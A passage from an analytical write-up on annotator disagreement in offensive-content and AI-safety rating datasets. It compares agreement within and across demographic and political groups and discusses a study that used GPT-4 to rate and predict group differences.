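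In the Twitter, Reddit and 4chan labels, all three values are between 0.98 and 1.04. The GAIs of the broad groups look similar in the two datasets, but only the YouTube labels show a political division. This makes sense, since people arguing under cable news videos are usually arguing about politics. A general sample of rude comments gives Democrats and Republicans less to disagree about. (Without the 17 annotators, the two values that involve Republicans fall to about 0.92, so I wouldn't rule out a smaller division there.)

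### Predicting what other groups find offensive

The YouTube annotators also predicted whether people with other political leanings would find each comment offensive. Pandita and colleagues hoped such predictions could let projects recruit from fewer groups. They found that Independents' predictions matched the views of Democrats and Republicans best, and concluded that Independents can stand in for both.

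But a prediction of another group's views is useful only if it matches them better than the predictor's own opinion does. The estimates for pairs of groups allow a rough comparison of the two.

| Who judged, and whose views they were compared with | Cross-kappa using predictions | Cross-kappa using own opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans, with Democrats | 0.140 | 0.128 |
| Democrats, with Republicans | 0.127 | 0.128 |
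| Independents, with Democrats | 0.183 | 0.172 |
| Democrats, with Independents | 0.145 | 0.172 |
| Independents, with Republicans | 0.163 | 0.184 |
| Republicans, with Independents | 0.171 | 0.184 |

On average the predictions do slightly worse, at 0.155 against 0.161. The differences are small and the last column is approximate, so predictions may help a little in some cases, but there is no evidence here that asking Independents to predict a Republican's reaction works better than asking for their own. Pandita and colleagues also warn against relying on Independents where comments contain coded insults, which people outside the targeted group may miss.

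The GAIs for predictions are easy to misread. The highest, 1.35, is for Democrats predicting Republicans' views, but even random groups had a median of 1.22 on the same comparison. This is because the GAI's numerator measures agreement among predictions, while its denominator compares predictions with real opinions.

### How much a shared background adds

Lists of the highest and lowest GAIs draw attention to exceptional groups, but they don't show how much better two people agree, on average, when they belong to the same group.

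| Dataset | Attribute | Agreement, same group | Agreement, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | Race or ethnicity | 0.172 | 0.173 |
| DICES-350 | Race and gender | 0.176 | 0.173 |
| D3 | Region | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| DIVE | Ethnicity and gender | 0.255 | 0.243 |
| YouTube | Political leaning | 0.170 | 0.160 |
| Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Political leaning | 0.262 | 0.254 |

Demographic groups explain very little of the disagreement in these datasets, and almost all of it would remain if every annotator came from the same group. Region adds the most, about 0.02, and race adds nothing in DICES-350. These averages can hide a small group with a strong view, such as young Black annotators in DIVE, but they limit how much demographic groups can explain overall.

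Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They had GPT-4 rate the DICES-350 conversations and correlated each of 112 annotators' labels with its ratings. If race and gender determined how people judge safety, members of a group should have similar correlations. The standard deviation of the correlations was 0.107 across all annotators and ranged from 0.075 among Latinx women to 0.132 among Asian men, so annotators within a group often varied as much as the whole pool. With only about 11 people per group, chance would produce roughly that range even if group membership made no difference.

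Comparing groups' correlations with GPT-4 measures variation in agreement with the model, not agreement among annotators. Two people could match GPT-4 equally well and still disagree with each other about many conversations. The dataset was also too small to rule out group differences. For example, random groups the same size as the group of Latinx women had correlations with GPT-4 ranging from 0.44 to 0.64.

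Movva and colleagues simplified the labels, which noticeably raised agreement. They used five yes-or-no safety criteria with no "unsure" category, and kept eight more annotators than Prabhakaran and colleagues did. When they split the annotators randomly in half, the two halves' average ratings had a correlation of 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies an agreement of about 0.25 between individuals, compared with 0.17 in Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis. Choices like these changed agreement by 0.08, more than any effect of a shared background in the table.

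Movva and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict which conversations White annotators would find more or less unsafe than Black, Asian or Latinx annotators would. Its predictions had almost no correlation with the observed differences, and the researchers suggest that current models may not understand how groups differ in their perceptions of harm. GPT-4 was a leading model at the time but is now several generations old. The weak correlation may also reflect noise in the ratings. If White and Black annotators' true average ratings had a correlation of 0.97, about four fifths of the variation in the gap between their observed averages would be noise, and even a model that understood both groups perfectly would do poorly on this test.
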